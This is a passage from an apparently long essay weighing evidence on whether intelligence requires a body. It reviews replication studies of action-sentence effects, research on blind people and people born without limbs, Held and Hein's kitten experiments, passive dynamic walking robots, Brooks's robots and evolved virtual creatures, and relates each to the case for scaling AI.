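A newer experiment undermines that argument. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, had volunteers chase virtual footballs under normal gravity and under gravity 10% weaker or stronger. Under stronger gravity, the volunteers tended to move away from the ball, as if they expected it to stay in the air longer than it did. A model that continually updates a prediction of where and when the ball will land, based partly on Earth's gravity, reproduced their paths, including the curves. A purely optical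 model did not, even with extra adjustable parameters. The two models are nearly indistinguishable under normal gravity, so earlier results that favoured the optical strategy may fit the predictive one as well.

The study is limited because it analysed only eleven people and hid the ball for the last tenth of each flight, which may have encouraged them to predict. Fielders may also use both methods. *Computational elements of natural vision* discusses a model of catching as optimal control under uncertainty. Aguado and López-Moliner describe a model by Belousov and colleagues in which the agent predicts in some situations, such as when it has little time to watch the ball, and reacts continuously in others.

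Coupling still matters if fielders predict, because each step changes what they see and so corrects the prediction. The newer experiment challenges the stronger claim that coupling makes an internal model unnecessary. The optical strategy also may not explain how fielders know which balls are out of reach. Wilson and Golonka suggest that a fielder running at full speed can tell from the ball's continuing acceleration, but Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) found in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people do not base these judgments on optical acceleration cancellation.

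For AI, the outfielder example mainly supports the efficiency claim. A moving body with eyes can solve a hard physics problem by tracking one visual quantity, which takes far less computation than a full simulation. The solution also works without a living body, since McBeath and colleagues cite mobile robots that use it successfully. The example doesn't tell us much about general intelligence, because Wilson and Golonka themselves say that embodied solutions are for specific tasks, not general problems.

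### Understanding sentences by simulating action

Wilson and Golonka distinguish research on coupling from a more common kind, in which researchers look for ways the state of the body biases thought. Much of this second kind concerns language. The central idea of the language research is that people understand a sentence by simulating what it describes, so that reading about a kick partly activates the brain systems that control kicking.

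The best-known evidence is the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. Participants judged whether sentences such as "Art handed you the pen" and "You handed Art the pen" made sense. To answer yes, they had to move a hand towards or away from the body. In the first experiment, with 35 participants, they responded faster when their movement matched the direction of the action in the sentence. The interaction between sentence direction and movement direction was 155 milliseconds, almost 9% of the average response time of 1,766 milliseconds.

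Glenberg and Kaschak later joined a much larger team to test the effect again. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reports results from 1,278 participants in 18 laboratories. The team had excluded 214 others, mostly for making too many errors. They used a 2006 version of the task with recorded sentences, and published their analysis plan in advance.

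The plan also set thresholds for interpreting the size of the effect. For an average response of two seconds, the team would treat an effect below 50 milliseconds (2.5%) as negligible and inconsistent with the theory. An effect between 50 and 100 milliseconds would fit the theory but be smaller than earlier studies had found, and an effect above 100 milliseconds (5%) would fit both the theory and those studies. These thresholds allowed the team to run an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is reliably smaller than a chosen size. A nonsignificant result in an ordinary significance test doesn't show this, because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real effect.

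In the 12 laboratories that tested native English speakers, the average times before participants began to move were:

| Action in the sentence | Response towards the body | Response away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the body | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Away from the body | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

Subtracting the matching times from the mismatching ones gives the interaction:

(1,929 + 1,941) − (1,928 + 1,942) = 0

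The 95% confidence interval ran from about −0.6% to +0.4% of response time, well inside the negligible range. The other six laboratories tested proficient non-native speakers and also found an effect close to zero. No laboratory found a statistically significant effect.

### How much the failed replication shows

Morey and colleagues conclude that their result weakens confidence in this version of the task and in similar experiments, but has no clear implications for studies that use different methods. Zwaan (2021), in *Two Challenges to “Embodied Cognition” Research And How to Overcome Them*, agrees that the result does not refute embodied cognition as a whole, mainly because he thinks the term covers a loose collection of theories rather than a single testable one.

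Zwaan, who also took part in the replication, distinguishes direct replications, which repeat a procedure, from conceptual ones, which test the same idea in a new way. A direct replication provides little evidence about anything beyond the procedure it repeats. Conceptual replications are biased in favour of the idea, because researchers can dismiss failures as poor tests and publish the successes. If there is no real effect and researchers try 20 independent variations, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. He proposes that supporters, neutral researchers and sceptics each design and preregister a test, and that another laboratory then repeat each one.

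He also warns against generalising from words to stories. Someone who reads the word "pinch" by itself may take it as a command and prepare to pinch. Even if such effects are reliable, stories are seldom about simple actions. "The Ugly Duckling" is about exclusion and transformation, and simulating how a duck swims would do little to help a reader understand either.

In the consensus paper *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (2023), Körner, Castillo and ten colleagues, including Glenberg, defend a smaller version of the effect that depends on timing. They cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Winter, Dudschig and Kaup that found a positive effect (*d* = 0.21) when people responded soon after the sentence and a reversed effect (*d* = −0.14) after a longer delay. The statistic *d* expresses a difference in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

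Körner and colleagues suggest that timing also explains the failed replication. In almost every laboratory, participants fell into two clusters, one with a positive effect and one with a negative effect. Some participants may have planned their movement before they understood the sentence and others after, so that the two effects cancelled out. They call this explanation speculation. At present it makes the theory hard to test, because the theory would be compatible with speeding up, slowing down or an average effect of zero. To test it properly, researchers would have to predict, before seeing the results, which participants will show which effect.

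One of the more successful experiments used an invented word. Some participants learned that a "mende" was a head with electrodes implanted in it, and others that it was an artificial foot. They then judged sentences such as "You scratch your mende" by moving a hand up or down, and were faster when the movement matched the mende's location. Two large runs gave effects of 0.14 and 0.15. If the result is right, people can connect a new concept with movement after learning it only from words. But the participants already knew where heads and feet are, so the experiment does not show that words would be enough for a learner without a body.

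### Effects that have held up better

Individual words provide the most extensive evidence for simulation, though the effects depend on timing and on the task. People take longer to confirm that a blender can be loud after confirming that cranberries can be tart than after confirming that leaves can rustle, apparently because they have to switch from taste to hearing. Reading "left" or "right" also helps people notice something on that side of a screen. Colour effects are less stable. People respond faster to the word "raspberry" if the button they press is red, but the effect disappeared for whole sentences when researchers added items with no typical colour.

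Some apparent effects of sentences may come from individual words. Schütt, Dudschig and colleagues (2022), in *Sentence-based mental simulations*, point out that a sentence ending in "to you" might prompt a movement towards the body through those two words alone. Consistent with this, an earlier study found that people who read that an eagle was *not* in the sky still responded faster to a picture of an eagle with outstretched wings. To separate the two kinds of effect, Schütt and colleagues wrote sentences such as "The egg was in the fridge as Mary ate". "Fridge" suggests a whole egg and "ate" suggests a peeled one, but only the whole egg fits the sentence. In two experiments people responded faster to the picture that fitted the sentence, which is good evidence that they had formed an image of the situation and not only of separate words. That image could be visual, though, and need not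 involve any preparation for movement.

The most useful findings come from experiments on teaching children to read, which Körner and colleagues review. Children read a story about a farm and moved a toy farmer, cart and barn to act out each sentence. They understood the story better, often much better, than children who only saw the toys, but the benefit did not carry over to new stories without toys. When teachers then taught children to imagine moving the toys, the benefit did carry over. Movement therefore helped the children to learn a skill that they could later use without moving. This fits a causal role for the hands better than a constitutive one, although imagining the movements may still use the brain's motor systems.

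Research on facial feedback, the idea that facial expressions influence feelings, took a similar course. In 1988 Fritz Strack and colleagues reported that people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, than while holding it between their lips. Seventeen laboratories repeated the experiment in 2016 and found almost no difference. In 2022 Nicholas Coles and colleagues published the Many Smiles study, which supporters and critics of the idea designed together. It tested 3,878 people in 19 countries. Participants felt happier after copying smiles in photographs or moving their facial muscles as instructed, but the evidence from the pen task was inconclusive. Facial expressions thus seem to have some influence on emotion, though the most famous demonstration of this effect is unreliable.

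### From milliseconds to machines

Even if the original 155-millisecond delay had replicated perfectly, people would still have understood the sentences and only taken a little longer to respond when the directions conflicted. In the replication, native speakers were right about 96% to 97% of the time whichever way they had to move. Such a delay can show that movement and comprehension influence each other, but not that comprehension requires the motor system.

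A delay also does not show at what stage the influence occurs. A person might understand the sentence first and have difficulty only in choosing the movement, or might simulate the action only because the task rewards it. Körner and colleagues discuss both possibilities and conclude that simulation plays some useful role in understanding, but they do not endorse the strong theory that understanding consists entirely of simulation. To test whether simulation is necessary, researchers must find out what happens when the body's contribution is missing or disrupted, as in studies of people born without limbs and experiments with brain stimulation.

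Even if people turned out to need simulation to understand sentences, language models might not. This need would count against scaling only if the models misunderstood some sentences however much text and computation they were given. Human response times cannot identify such sentences, but researchers can look for them by testing the models directly.

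## People with atypical bodies or senses, and studies of the brain

If an ability depends on a particular bodily experience, people who never had that experience should lack the ability. Studying these people can therefore test whether the experience is necessary, which the delays in the action-sentence experiments could not do. One person born without arms who understands reaching as well as anyone else would be enough to show that understanding it doesn't require having arms.

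The test is much less informative when a person fails. Conditions that people are born with often affect several things at once, so something other than the missing experience may have caused the failure. Success shows only that the task can be done without that experience, and most people may still do it in another way.

Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, review such cases together with research on brain damage and on healthy people whose senses or movements are kept busy. They ask what simulation contributes to understanding a concept. It could be:

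- *necessary*, so that nobody could understand the concept without it;
- *useful*, so that people understand less well or more slowly when it fails;
- *idle*, so that it accompanies understanding but contributes nothing.

### Hands, faces and actions

People take longer to decide whether a drawing shows a left or a right hand if the hand is in a position that would be awkward for their own. Many psychologists inferred that people solve the task by mentally moving their own hand into place. Vannuscorps, Pillon and Andres (2012), in *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task*, gave the task to DC, a 51-year-old man born with no left arm and only two fingers on a shortened right upper arm. He had never felt a phantom limb.

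DC and seven men of similar age and education judged 56 drawings of hands, five times each. DC was right 97% of the time and took 1,237 milliseconds on average, while the others were right 91% of the time and took 1,277 milliseconds. Neither difference was statistically significant. Awkward positions slowed DC in much the same way as they slowed the others. With hands drawn from the thumb side, for example, he and the other men were all slowest when a right hand was turned by 150 degrees and a left hand by 210 degrees, which are hard positions to reach.

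So the delay that psychologists had interpreted as a sign of motor simulation can occur in someone who has never had a hand to move. Vannuscorps and colleagues suggest that the visual system stores information about how limbs can move. DC may be unusual, since Ostarek and Bottini report that people born without one or both hands typically take about a second longer than others on this task. Experience with hands may well help most people, even though DC did the task without it.

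Faces provide a similar test. According to one popular theory, people recognise expressions quickly and accurately only because they covertly imitate them. In *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020) tested 11 people with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that paralyses most or all of the face from birth. The tests were hard. In one, an expression appeared for only 150 milliseconds, and in others participants saw only the eyes or had to tell fake smiles from genuine ones.

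Two of the 11 met every criterion for normal performance. They scored well enough on all five tests of expression, did no worse on them than on tests of recognising identity and emotional speech, and made the same kinds of mistakes as the 25 controls. One of the two had some of the most severe paralysis in the group.

Two out of 11 sounds low, but the standard was strict. A typical person has about an 80% chance of passing the cut-off on any one test. If results on the five tests were independent, the chance of passing all of them would be

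0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

so only three or four out of 11 typical people would pass. The real number would probably be higher, because people who do well on one such test tend to do well on the others. The group may still have been worse than average, but Moebius syndrome often affects eyesight and other abilities as well as the face. Seven of the nine who fell short did as badly or worse at recognising identity or emotional speech, for which the theory does not require imitation.

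A later study found a task in which missing limbs did seem to matter. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, showed eight people born without upper limbs an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. The clips grew longer in steps, and these participants needed no more steps than 27 controls did (a median of 4.3 against 4.7). Both groups then watched films in which only 12 dots marked an actor's head and main joints. Seven of the eight had legs, which allowed a comparison between actions they could imitate and actions they could not:

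| Median number recognised, out of 20 | Arm actions | Leg actions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people born without upper limbs | 10 | 18 |
| Controls | 14 | 17 |

The eighth participant, who also had no legs, did worse than the controls on both kinds of action. Both groups recognised nearly all of the same arm actions when an actor mimed them in ordinary video.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza propose that people usually recognise a clear action by matching it to a visual memory. If the match fails, they can covertly copy the movement, which keeps it in mind for longer and may help them identify it. Lip-reading similarly helps people follow speech in a noisy room, though they can understand speech without it. The evidence is moderate, since the data favoured a specific difficulty with arm actions by about seven to one. The same researchers had earlier analysed only five of the participants and concluded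 that vision was enough even when actions were shown as dots.

These results fit the efficiency claim better than the impossibility claim. A body provides another way to interpret poor visual information, so a system without one might need clearer images or more practice to do as well.

### What blind people know about colour and animals

Ostarek and Bottini point out that the evidence from missing limbs has a gap, because DC had seen other people's hands all his life and could have simulated how a moving hand looks, if not how it feels. Blind people can also learn some visual words through their other senses. Things that glimmer, for example, are often smooth to the touch. Colour is a harder test because people can perceive it only by sight. The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow and still mistake yellow for a texture.

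The neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her group at Johns Hopkins University have studied what people blind from birth know. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. They also scored how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, giving higher scores when people used fewer words and agreed on them.

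| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' sorting | How easily sighted people described it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour, the easiest feature to describe. If blind people mainly memorised what sighted people told them, the groups should have agreed most about it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but can't infer that a polar bear is white from knowing that it is a bear.

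The mistakes support this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, but most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Inference also gave blind participants some better answers. More than half of them correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while most sighted participants said skin.

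*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the group's next study, which separated facts about colour from an understanding of how colour works. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. Both groups also reasoned similarly about invented objects from an imaginary island, which nobody in either group could have seen. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny concludes that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts.

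In a 2025 study from the same group, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked people how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both blind and sighted people gave higher numbers for a fairy tale book than for an instruction manual. Their estimates correlated strongly with other people's ratings of how much having many colours would help each object do its job (0.82 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group). One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children, and that colours attract children's attention. A text-only version of GPT-4 gave similar but not identical estimates.

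Ostarek and Bottini cite two brain-imaging studies against a possible defence of simulation, that blind people represent colours through another sense. Locke, for example, wrote of a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. In sighted people, a visual area of the brain responded in similar ways to similar colours. In blind people, this pattern appeared instead in parts of the temporal lobe that researchers associate with language and abstract knowledge. Some people blind from birth also judge the similarities between colours much as sighted people do, putting them in the order of the colour wheel. Ostarek and Bottini conclude that simulation is not strictly necessary for understanding a concept, though they acknowledge that the imaging evidence is only correlational.

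Blind people do not develop vague substitutes for visual concepts either. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites research in which blind adults' brains responded differently to words for things they could not perceive, such as "rainbow", than to abstract words such as "freedom". But in the 2025 study *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people shared much of their knowledge but differed in fine detail, most of all about animals. In the sorting task, every blind participant's grouping by colour was distinguishable from those of sighted people. This supports a mild domain claim that lacking a sense leaves gaps in knowledge that other people's words do not reliably fill.

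### Held and Hein's kittens

The most famous evidence that learning requires movement comes from a 1963 experiment in which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reared kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a lighted carousel. One kitten in each pair could walk, and its movements carried the other one around, so that both saw much the same things. After eight weeks, the researchers put the kittens on a "visual cliff", a surface with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but the ones that had been carried showed no sign of doing so.

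Held and Hein concluded that animals have to produce their own movements to learn to guide them by sight. In a 1970 follow-up, Hein and other colleagues let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens later passed the tests with the eye they had used while walking but failed with the other, so a general fear of moving probably did not explain the failures. In another experiment, passive experience delayed learning but did not prevent it. Kittens that had first been passengers took significantly longer to learn a simple response once they could walk.

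Held's group found something similar in adults who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. The adults adapted if they walked around, but not if an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. Other laboratories had trouble repeating such results, and some found that people adapted without moving at all.

The kitten experiment also proved hard to replicate. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues tested whether the passengers had paid less attention. They let some kittens that could not walk watch toy cars race around a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups learned to distinguish depth, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. The drivers controlled their own movement, but the kittens that watched the cars could move their heads without controlling where they went. Attention may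 therefore have mattered more than walking.

A model that learns from someone else's video resembles a passenger kitten. The experiments give some reason to think it would learn to guide movement more slowly than a system that moves itself. But they tested visual control of movement in young animals and provide little evidence about abstract reasoning. If Walk is right, a learner might also overcome much of the disadvantage by choosing what to pay attention to, which it could do without moving itself.

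### Brain activity and its possible by-products

In 2004 Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller scanned the brains of people silently reading words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The words activated parts of the motor system that overlapped with, or lay next to, those that move the tongue, fingers and feet. Many supporters of embodied cognition took this as evidence that understanding words about movement uses some of the same parts of the brain as moving does.

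Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza replied in 2008 that the activity may be a by-product. In their view, people store concepts in an abstract form connected to the sensory and motor systems. Reading "kick" may activate the motor system through these connections, even if the reader doesn't need that activity to understand the word. They still think a concept would be isolated or impoverished without the connections. Brain scans can't decide between the two accounts, because both predict the same activity. Mahon and Caramazza proposed testing whether understanding suffers when the motor system is suppressed or impaired.

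Researchers can use magnetic pulses to briefly disturb activity in a small part of the brain, a method called transcranial magnetic stimulation. Ostarek and Bottini review conflicting results from this method. Stimulating areas that control the hand made people faster at deciding whether action verbs were real words, but slower at judging whether they were concrete. In another study, stimulation had no effect when people judged whether verbs referred to actions, although that task should depend most on knowledge of actions. Even a reliable effect would be hard to interpret, because a pulse to the motor system can also affect the visual areas connected to it.

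Evidence from brain damage is also mixed. Many studies have found that people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, have particular trouble with action words. But many of these studies compared verbs with nouns, which differ in other ways too. A 2019 study, whose design reviewers had approved in advance, used carefully matched language and found no evidence of the deficit. Vannuscorps and Caramazza describe a patient, J.R., who had increasing difficulty performing actions over three years because of damage to motor regions of the brain. J.R. could still recognise other people's actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people could. Ostarek and Bottini caution that such a patient may compensate by relying more on vision.

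The best evidence against the by-product account comes from experiments that disrupt visual processing in healthy people. In one experiment, meaningless visual patterns made people worse at answering questions about an object's appearance, such as whether a table is round, but not about its category, such as whether a table is furniture. In a larger experiment, 205 people judged whether words named living things while doing a visual task with nonsense shapes. The task interfered more with words for things that people know mostly by sight. If visual activity were only a by-product, disrupting it should not have affected people's answers.

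So far this evidence is mainly about single words. In one study of whole sentences, visual interference did not reliably remove the advantage for pictures that matched the sentence. Experiments that occupy people's hands have given less consistent results than those that occupy their eyes.

Ostarek and Bottini reject the view that simulation is necessary, mainly because some blind people understand colour. They also reject the view that it has no function, mainly because of the visual interference experiments. This leaves the view that simulation is useful, at least when people need to retrieve visual information about a word's meaning. The study of moving dots suggests that motor simulation can be useful too. That result deserves some extra weight because Caramazza, one of its two authors, had co-written the reply arguing that simulation is a by-product.

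If simulation is useful but not necessary for understanding a given concept, it seems to help produce that understanding rather than being part of it. But some theorists would say that sighted people's understanding of colour includes visual simulation, while blind people's understanding consists of something else. This disagreement matters little to the case for scaling, because on either view a thinker can gain much of the same knowledge in another way.

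### One missing experience at a time

Everyone in these studies had a body and several senses. DC could see, walk and move his feet. The people with facial paralysis had seen faces all their lives, and the blind participants could touch, hear and move around. They had also all inherited brains that evolved in animals with limbs and eyes.

The studies therefore show that people can replace particular experiences, but not that anyone could replace all of them at once. Similarly, switching off a twin-engined aircraft's engines one at a time would not reveal that it needs at least one to keep flying. Ostarek and Bottini's conclusion that simulation is not strictly necessary has the same limit. A person who cannot see red may understand it partly through ideas such as *object*, *surface* and *similar*, and may have learned those ideas by handling things.

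Locke thought that a blind person could learn the shape of an unfamiliar statue from a description, because the person had felt other shapes, but could not learn its colour this way. Kim and colleagues found that blind people knew more about animals' shapes than about their colours, and say that their results do not fully rule out Locke's explanation. If this explanation is right, language works best when it can build on experience that the listener already has, and a learner with no senses would have no such experience.

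These cases are strong evidence against any version of the impossibility claim in which general intelligence requires one particular bodily experience, such as seeing or handling objects, but not against the version in which any bodily experience would do. Testing that version in people would require someone who had lacked every sense from birth, and Chalmers knew of no such person. A text-only model is a closer test, though it learns from words written by people who have bodies.

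## How much of the work a body does: walking machines and simulated creatures

People born without hands or sight show which abilities survive the loss of part of the body, but not how much work a suitable body saves the brain. Engineers can study that by designing a body and seeing how much is left for its controller to do. A springy leg, for example, absorbs a bump before any sensor has registered it. *Morphological computation* is the idea that a body's shape and materials do work that a controller would otherwise have to compute. The name is slightly misleading, because a leg that swings under gravity doesn't solve equations but makes it unnecessary for the controller to solve them.

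### A machine that walks without a controller

The aeronautical engineer Tad McGeer was inspired by a toy that waddles down ramps by itself. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a pair of stiff legs, hinged at the hip, that walk down a gentle slope with only gravity to drive and steer them. McGeer explained the machine by starting with a wagon wheel and changing it in stages.

Suppose first that the wheel has no rim and rolls on the ends of its spokes. It loses speed whenever a new spoke hits the ground. If nearly all its mass is at the hub and the angle between spokes is 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees, typical of the angle between a walking person's legs), the fraction of its speed that it keeps at each impact is

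cos 0.6 ≈ 0.83

On level ground, the wheel has about 15% of its original speed left after ten impacts. On a slope, gravity restores some energy at every step, and the wheel settles at the speed where gains and losses balance. If a push speeds it up, it loses more energy at each impact but gains the same amount from the slope, so it slows down again.

Now suppose the wheel keeps its rim, but someone cuts the rim halfway between the spokes and removes all but two spokes with their pieces of rim. That leaves two legs with large curved feet, joined at the hip. One leg rolls along the ground while the other swings forward like a pendulum. If the step length suits the speed, the swinging foot lands just as the other foot reaches the end of its rim. The rolling then continues without a jolt, and in theory the machine could walk on level ground forever. McGeer calculated that each step takes about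 65% of the leg's natural pendulum period, however long the step is, so the leg's proportions set the rhythm of the walk.

A real machine has smaller feet and a lighter hip, so it loses some energy at each footfall. McGeer's machine made up the loss by walking down a 2.5% slope, at 0.46 metres a second. He also calculated how a small disturbance changes as the machine walks. He split the disturbance into three components, which each step multiplies by 0.70, −0.05 and −0.83, where a minus sign means that the error changes direction. Because all three numbers are smaller than 1 in size, the disturbance dies away without anything measuring or correcting it. The most persistent component falls to about 16% of its original size after ten steps.

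The design has to be right, though. A little friction in the hip can stop the machine from walking, and moving the legs' centre of mass by a few millimetres noticeably changes how it starts. Many such walkers tolerate an error of only a few per cent in the starting speed of the supporting leg. McGeer's test machine needed small motors to lift its feet clear of the ground, and they wasted about 3 joules a step, while the walking itself used only 0.2. His calculations suggested that knees that bend passively could lift the feet instead.

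### Adding a little power

Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005), in *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers*, replaced the slope with small motors or air-powered muscles. They built three robots, at Cornell University, Delft University of Technology and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and compared them with people and with Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, which controlled the angle of every joint at all times. Their measure was the cost of transport, the energy used divided by weight times distance. The Cornell robot weighed 12.7 kilograms and used 11 watts to walk at 0.4 metres a second, so its cost was

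11 / (12.7 × 9.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.2

| Walker | Cost counting all energy | Cost counting only mechanical work |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | 0.02 or more |
| Asimo | 3.2 | 1.6 |

For its weight, the Cornell robot used about as much energy as a person and about a sixteenth as much as Asimo. The Delft and MIT robots did little mechanical work but used more total energy for their weight than Asimo. In the paper's *Supporting Online Material*, Collins and colleagues attribute the Delft figure mostly to losses from storing gas at high pressure, and the MIT figure to running a powerful computer on a light, slow robot. Asimo's figures are estimates. An earlier draft, *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (2004), derives them from the robot's weight, battery capacity and reported range, and a guess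 at the efficiency of its motors and gears.

The robots needed little computation to walk, as well as little energy. The Cornell robot's program had 68 lines and released a spring in one ankle when the other foot landed. Its processor received only about 20 bits of information per step. The Delft robot's program had about 30 lines.

These robots could also do much less than Asimo, which could turn, step sideways, climb stairs and stand on one foot. The Cornell robot could only walk forward, and even at its best it succeeded in about 30% of attempts. Scientific American reported that the robots could not climb stairs. Some of Asimo's extra energy and control therefore went toward versatility. Nobody has measured how much computation a passive design would save in a robot that could do everything Asimo did.

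The MIT robot provides better evidence about learning. Its controller had 35 adjustable numbers, and when all its outputs were zero, the robot moved like the unpowered ramp-walker it was based on. The learning program made small random changes to the numbers at every step and used the results to improve the walk. The robot typically learned to walk on level ground in ten minutes, or about 600 steps, without practising in simulation. Earlier attempts to teach two-legged robots had needed either an impractical number of trials or ready-made patterns of movement. The result supports the efficiency claim, at least for walking. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also tested the same learning program on a badly designed body.

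### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks also tried to reduce the computation needed for perception and planning. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review named after one of his papers, recounts that he rejected the assumption that a robot needs an internal inventory of separate objects, each identified and tracked over time. He argued instead that "The world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot can look again instead of consulting a stored description.

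In Brooks's subsumption architecture, robots such as Allen have layers of simple behaviours, and a higher layer can override a lower one. According to A History of AI, two people built his six-legged robot Genghis in twelve weeks, using servo motors from model aeroplanes. It weighed less than a kilogram and had no central brain. Brooks wanted to show NASA that swarms of cheap, independent robots could explore other planets in place of one large rover.

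Brooks's robots walked, wandered and avoided obstacles with very little computation. But a robot that has to remember which of six closed rooms contains its charger must store that location. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Brooks's design as "representation-lite", which allows some stored information. Brooks hoped this approach would extend to most of cognition, but the AI systems that now write software and prove theorems came from training large networks on recorded data.

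*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepts that researchers might want to study complete agents in real environments but denies that this requires robots. It proposes using operating systems and databases, where experiments cost less and require less specialised skill. Today's AI agents work in similar environments, running programs and observing the results. They get the continuous feedback that Brooks valued, though only about software.

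### Evolving bodies that learn

McGeer and Collins's team designed their machines by hand. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) used simulated evolution to design virtual creatures. Each creature had a sphere for a head and up to ten cylindrical limbs with motorised joints. Mutations added or removed limbs, changed their size or density, or altered how the joints moved. This allowed about 10^18 different bodies.

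The procedure combined evolution with learning:

1. The program generated 576 random bodies, and each one learned to control itself by reinforcement learning over 5 million interactions with its environment.
2. It then repeatedly chose four creatures at random and copied the body of the one that performed best at the end of its training, with a mutation.
3. The offspring inherited the body but none of the learning. Its neural network started from random settings.
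4. Each new creature replaced the oldest one in the population.

Some populations evolved on flat ground, some on randomly generated hills, steps and rubble, and some on the same rough ground with the added task of pushing a box to a target. An average run lasted about ten generations and trained 4,000 bodies. The creatures that evolved on rough ground tended to be longer and lower than those from flat ground, and the box-pushers developed arms that reached forward like pincers.

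To test whether some bodies make learning easier in general, Gupta and colleagues took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained them from scratch on eight new tasks, including climbing an incline, getting past obstacles, exploring and moving a ball. Bodies from the box-pushing environment did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight. The advantage of bodies from the harder environments grew when the creatures had only 1 million interactions to learn each task instead of 5 million. The creatures' bodies therefore affected both how fast they learned and how well they eventually performed.

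Part of this advantage may come from specialisation, since arms that evolved to push a box should help in a test that involves pushing one. Bodies that evolved on rough ground without boxes handled objects no better than bodies that evolved on flat ground, although they did better on most tests of agility and stability.

Gupta and colleagues also report a *morphological Baldwin effect*. More than a century ago, Baldwin suggested that behaviour animals must first learn can become instinctive over many generations, because evolution favours those that learn it quickly. In the simulation, evolution made learning faster by changing the body instead of adding instincts. Within ten generations, the best creatures needed only half as much training to reach a fixed standard. In one lineage, the eighth generation needed a fifth of the training to match the first generation's final performance, and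 ended up performing twice as well.

Learning sped up even though the program selected creatures only for their final performance. Gupta and colleagues think the same physical traits improved both final performance and learning speed. Over the generations, bodies became more stable and used less energy for their weight, and the energy-efficient ones learned faster. This explanation rests on correlations, so it is less secure than the finding that learning sped up.

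*Lamarck's Revenge* (2023) reports an even larger effect in other simulated robots. The gain from learning was about 14 times as large when bodies could evolve as when they stayed fixed, and about 20 times as large when offspring also inherited what their parents had learned. But the fixed bodies were random, so these figures mainly reflect how much a bad body can hold a learner back, and they don't compare having a good body with having none.

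None of these tasks required abstract reasoning. Gupta and colleagues mention a conjecture that bodies that make movement easy to learn leave animals free to learn more complex things, including language in humans. Their experiment didn't test this, and the effect would matter only to a learner that has to control a body.

The whole experiment also took place inside computers. A real leg swings without costing its controller any computation, whereas the simulator had to calculate every swing and collision. Finding good bodies was expensive too, since training 4,000 of them for 5 million interactions each takes 20 billion interactions. If a better body saves each later learner at most half of its 5 million, the search pays for itself only after

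20,000,000,000 / 2,500,000 = 8,000 learners

This calculation leaves out the better final performance, but it shows where the savings come from. A well-adapted body is the result of an earlier search that the creature does not have to repeat. Human infants benefit from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, 1,152 processors carried out the search in less than 16 hours, so computation can produce at least some of what a body contributes.

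### Mitchell's criticism and the body as a factor

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists "Intelligence is all in the brain" among four fallacies that make AI researchers overconfident. She criticises the idea that building human-level AI means matching the brain's computing capacity and then finding the right software. One of her examples is a report that judged 10^15 operations a second probably enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, on which she comments, "No body needed!" She also quotes Brooks's complaint that ever faster chips made researchers think they were making progress when they may have been stuck.

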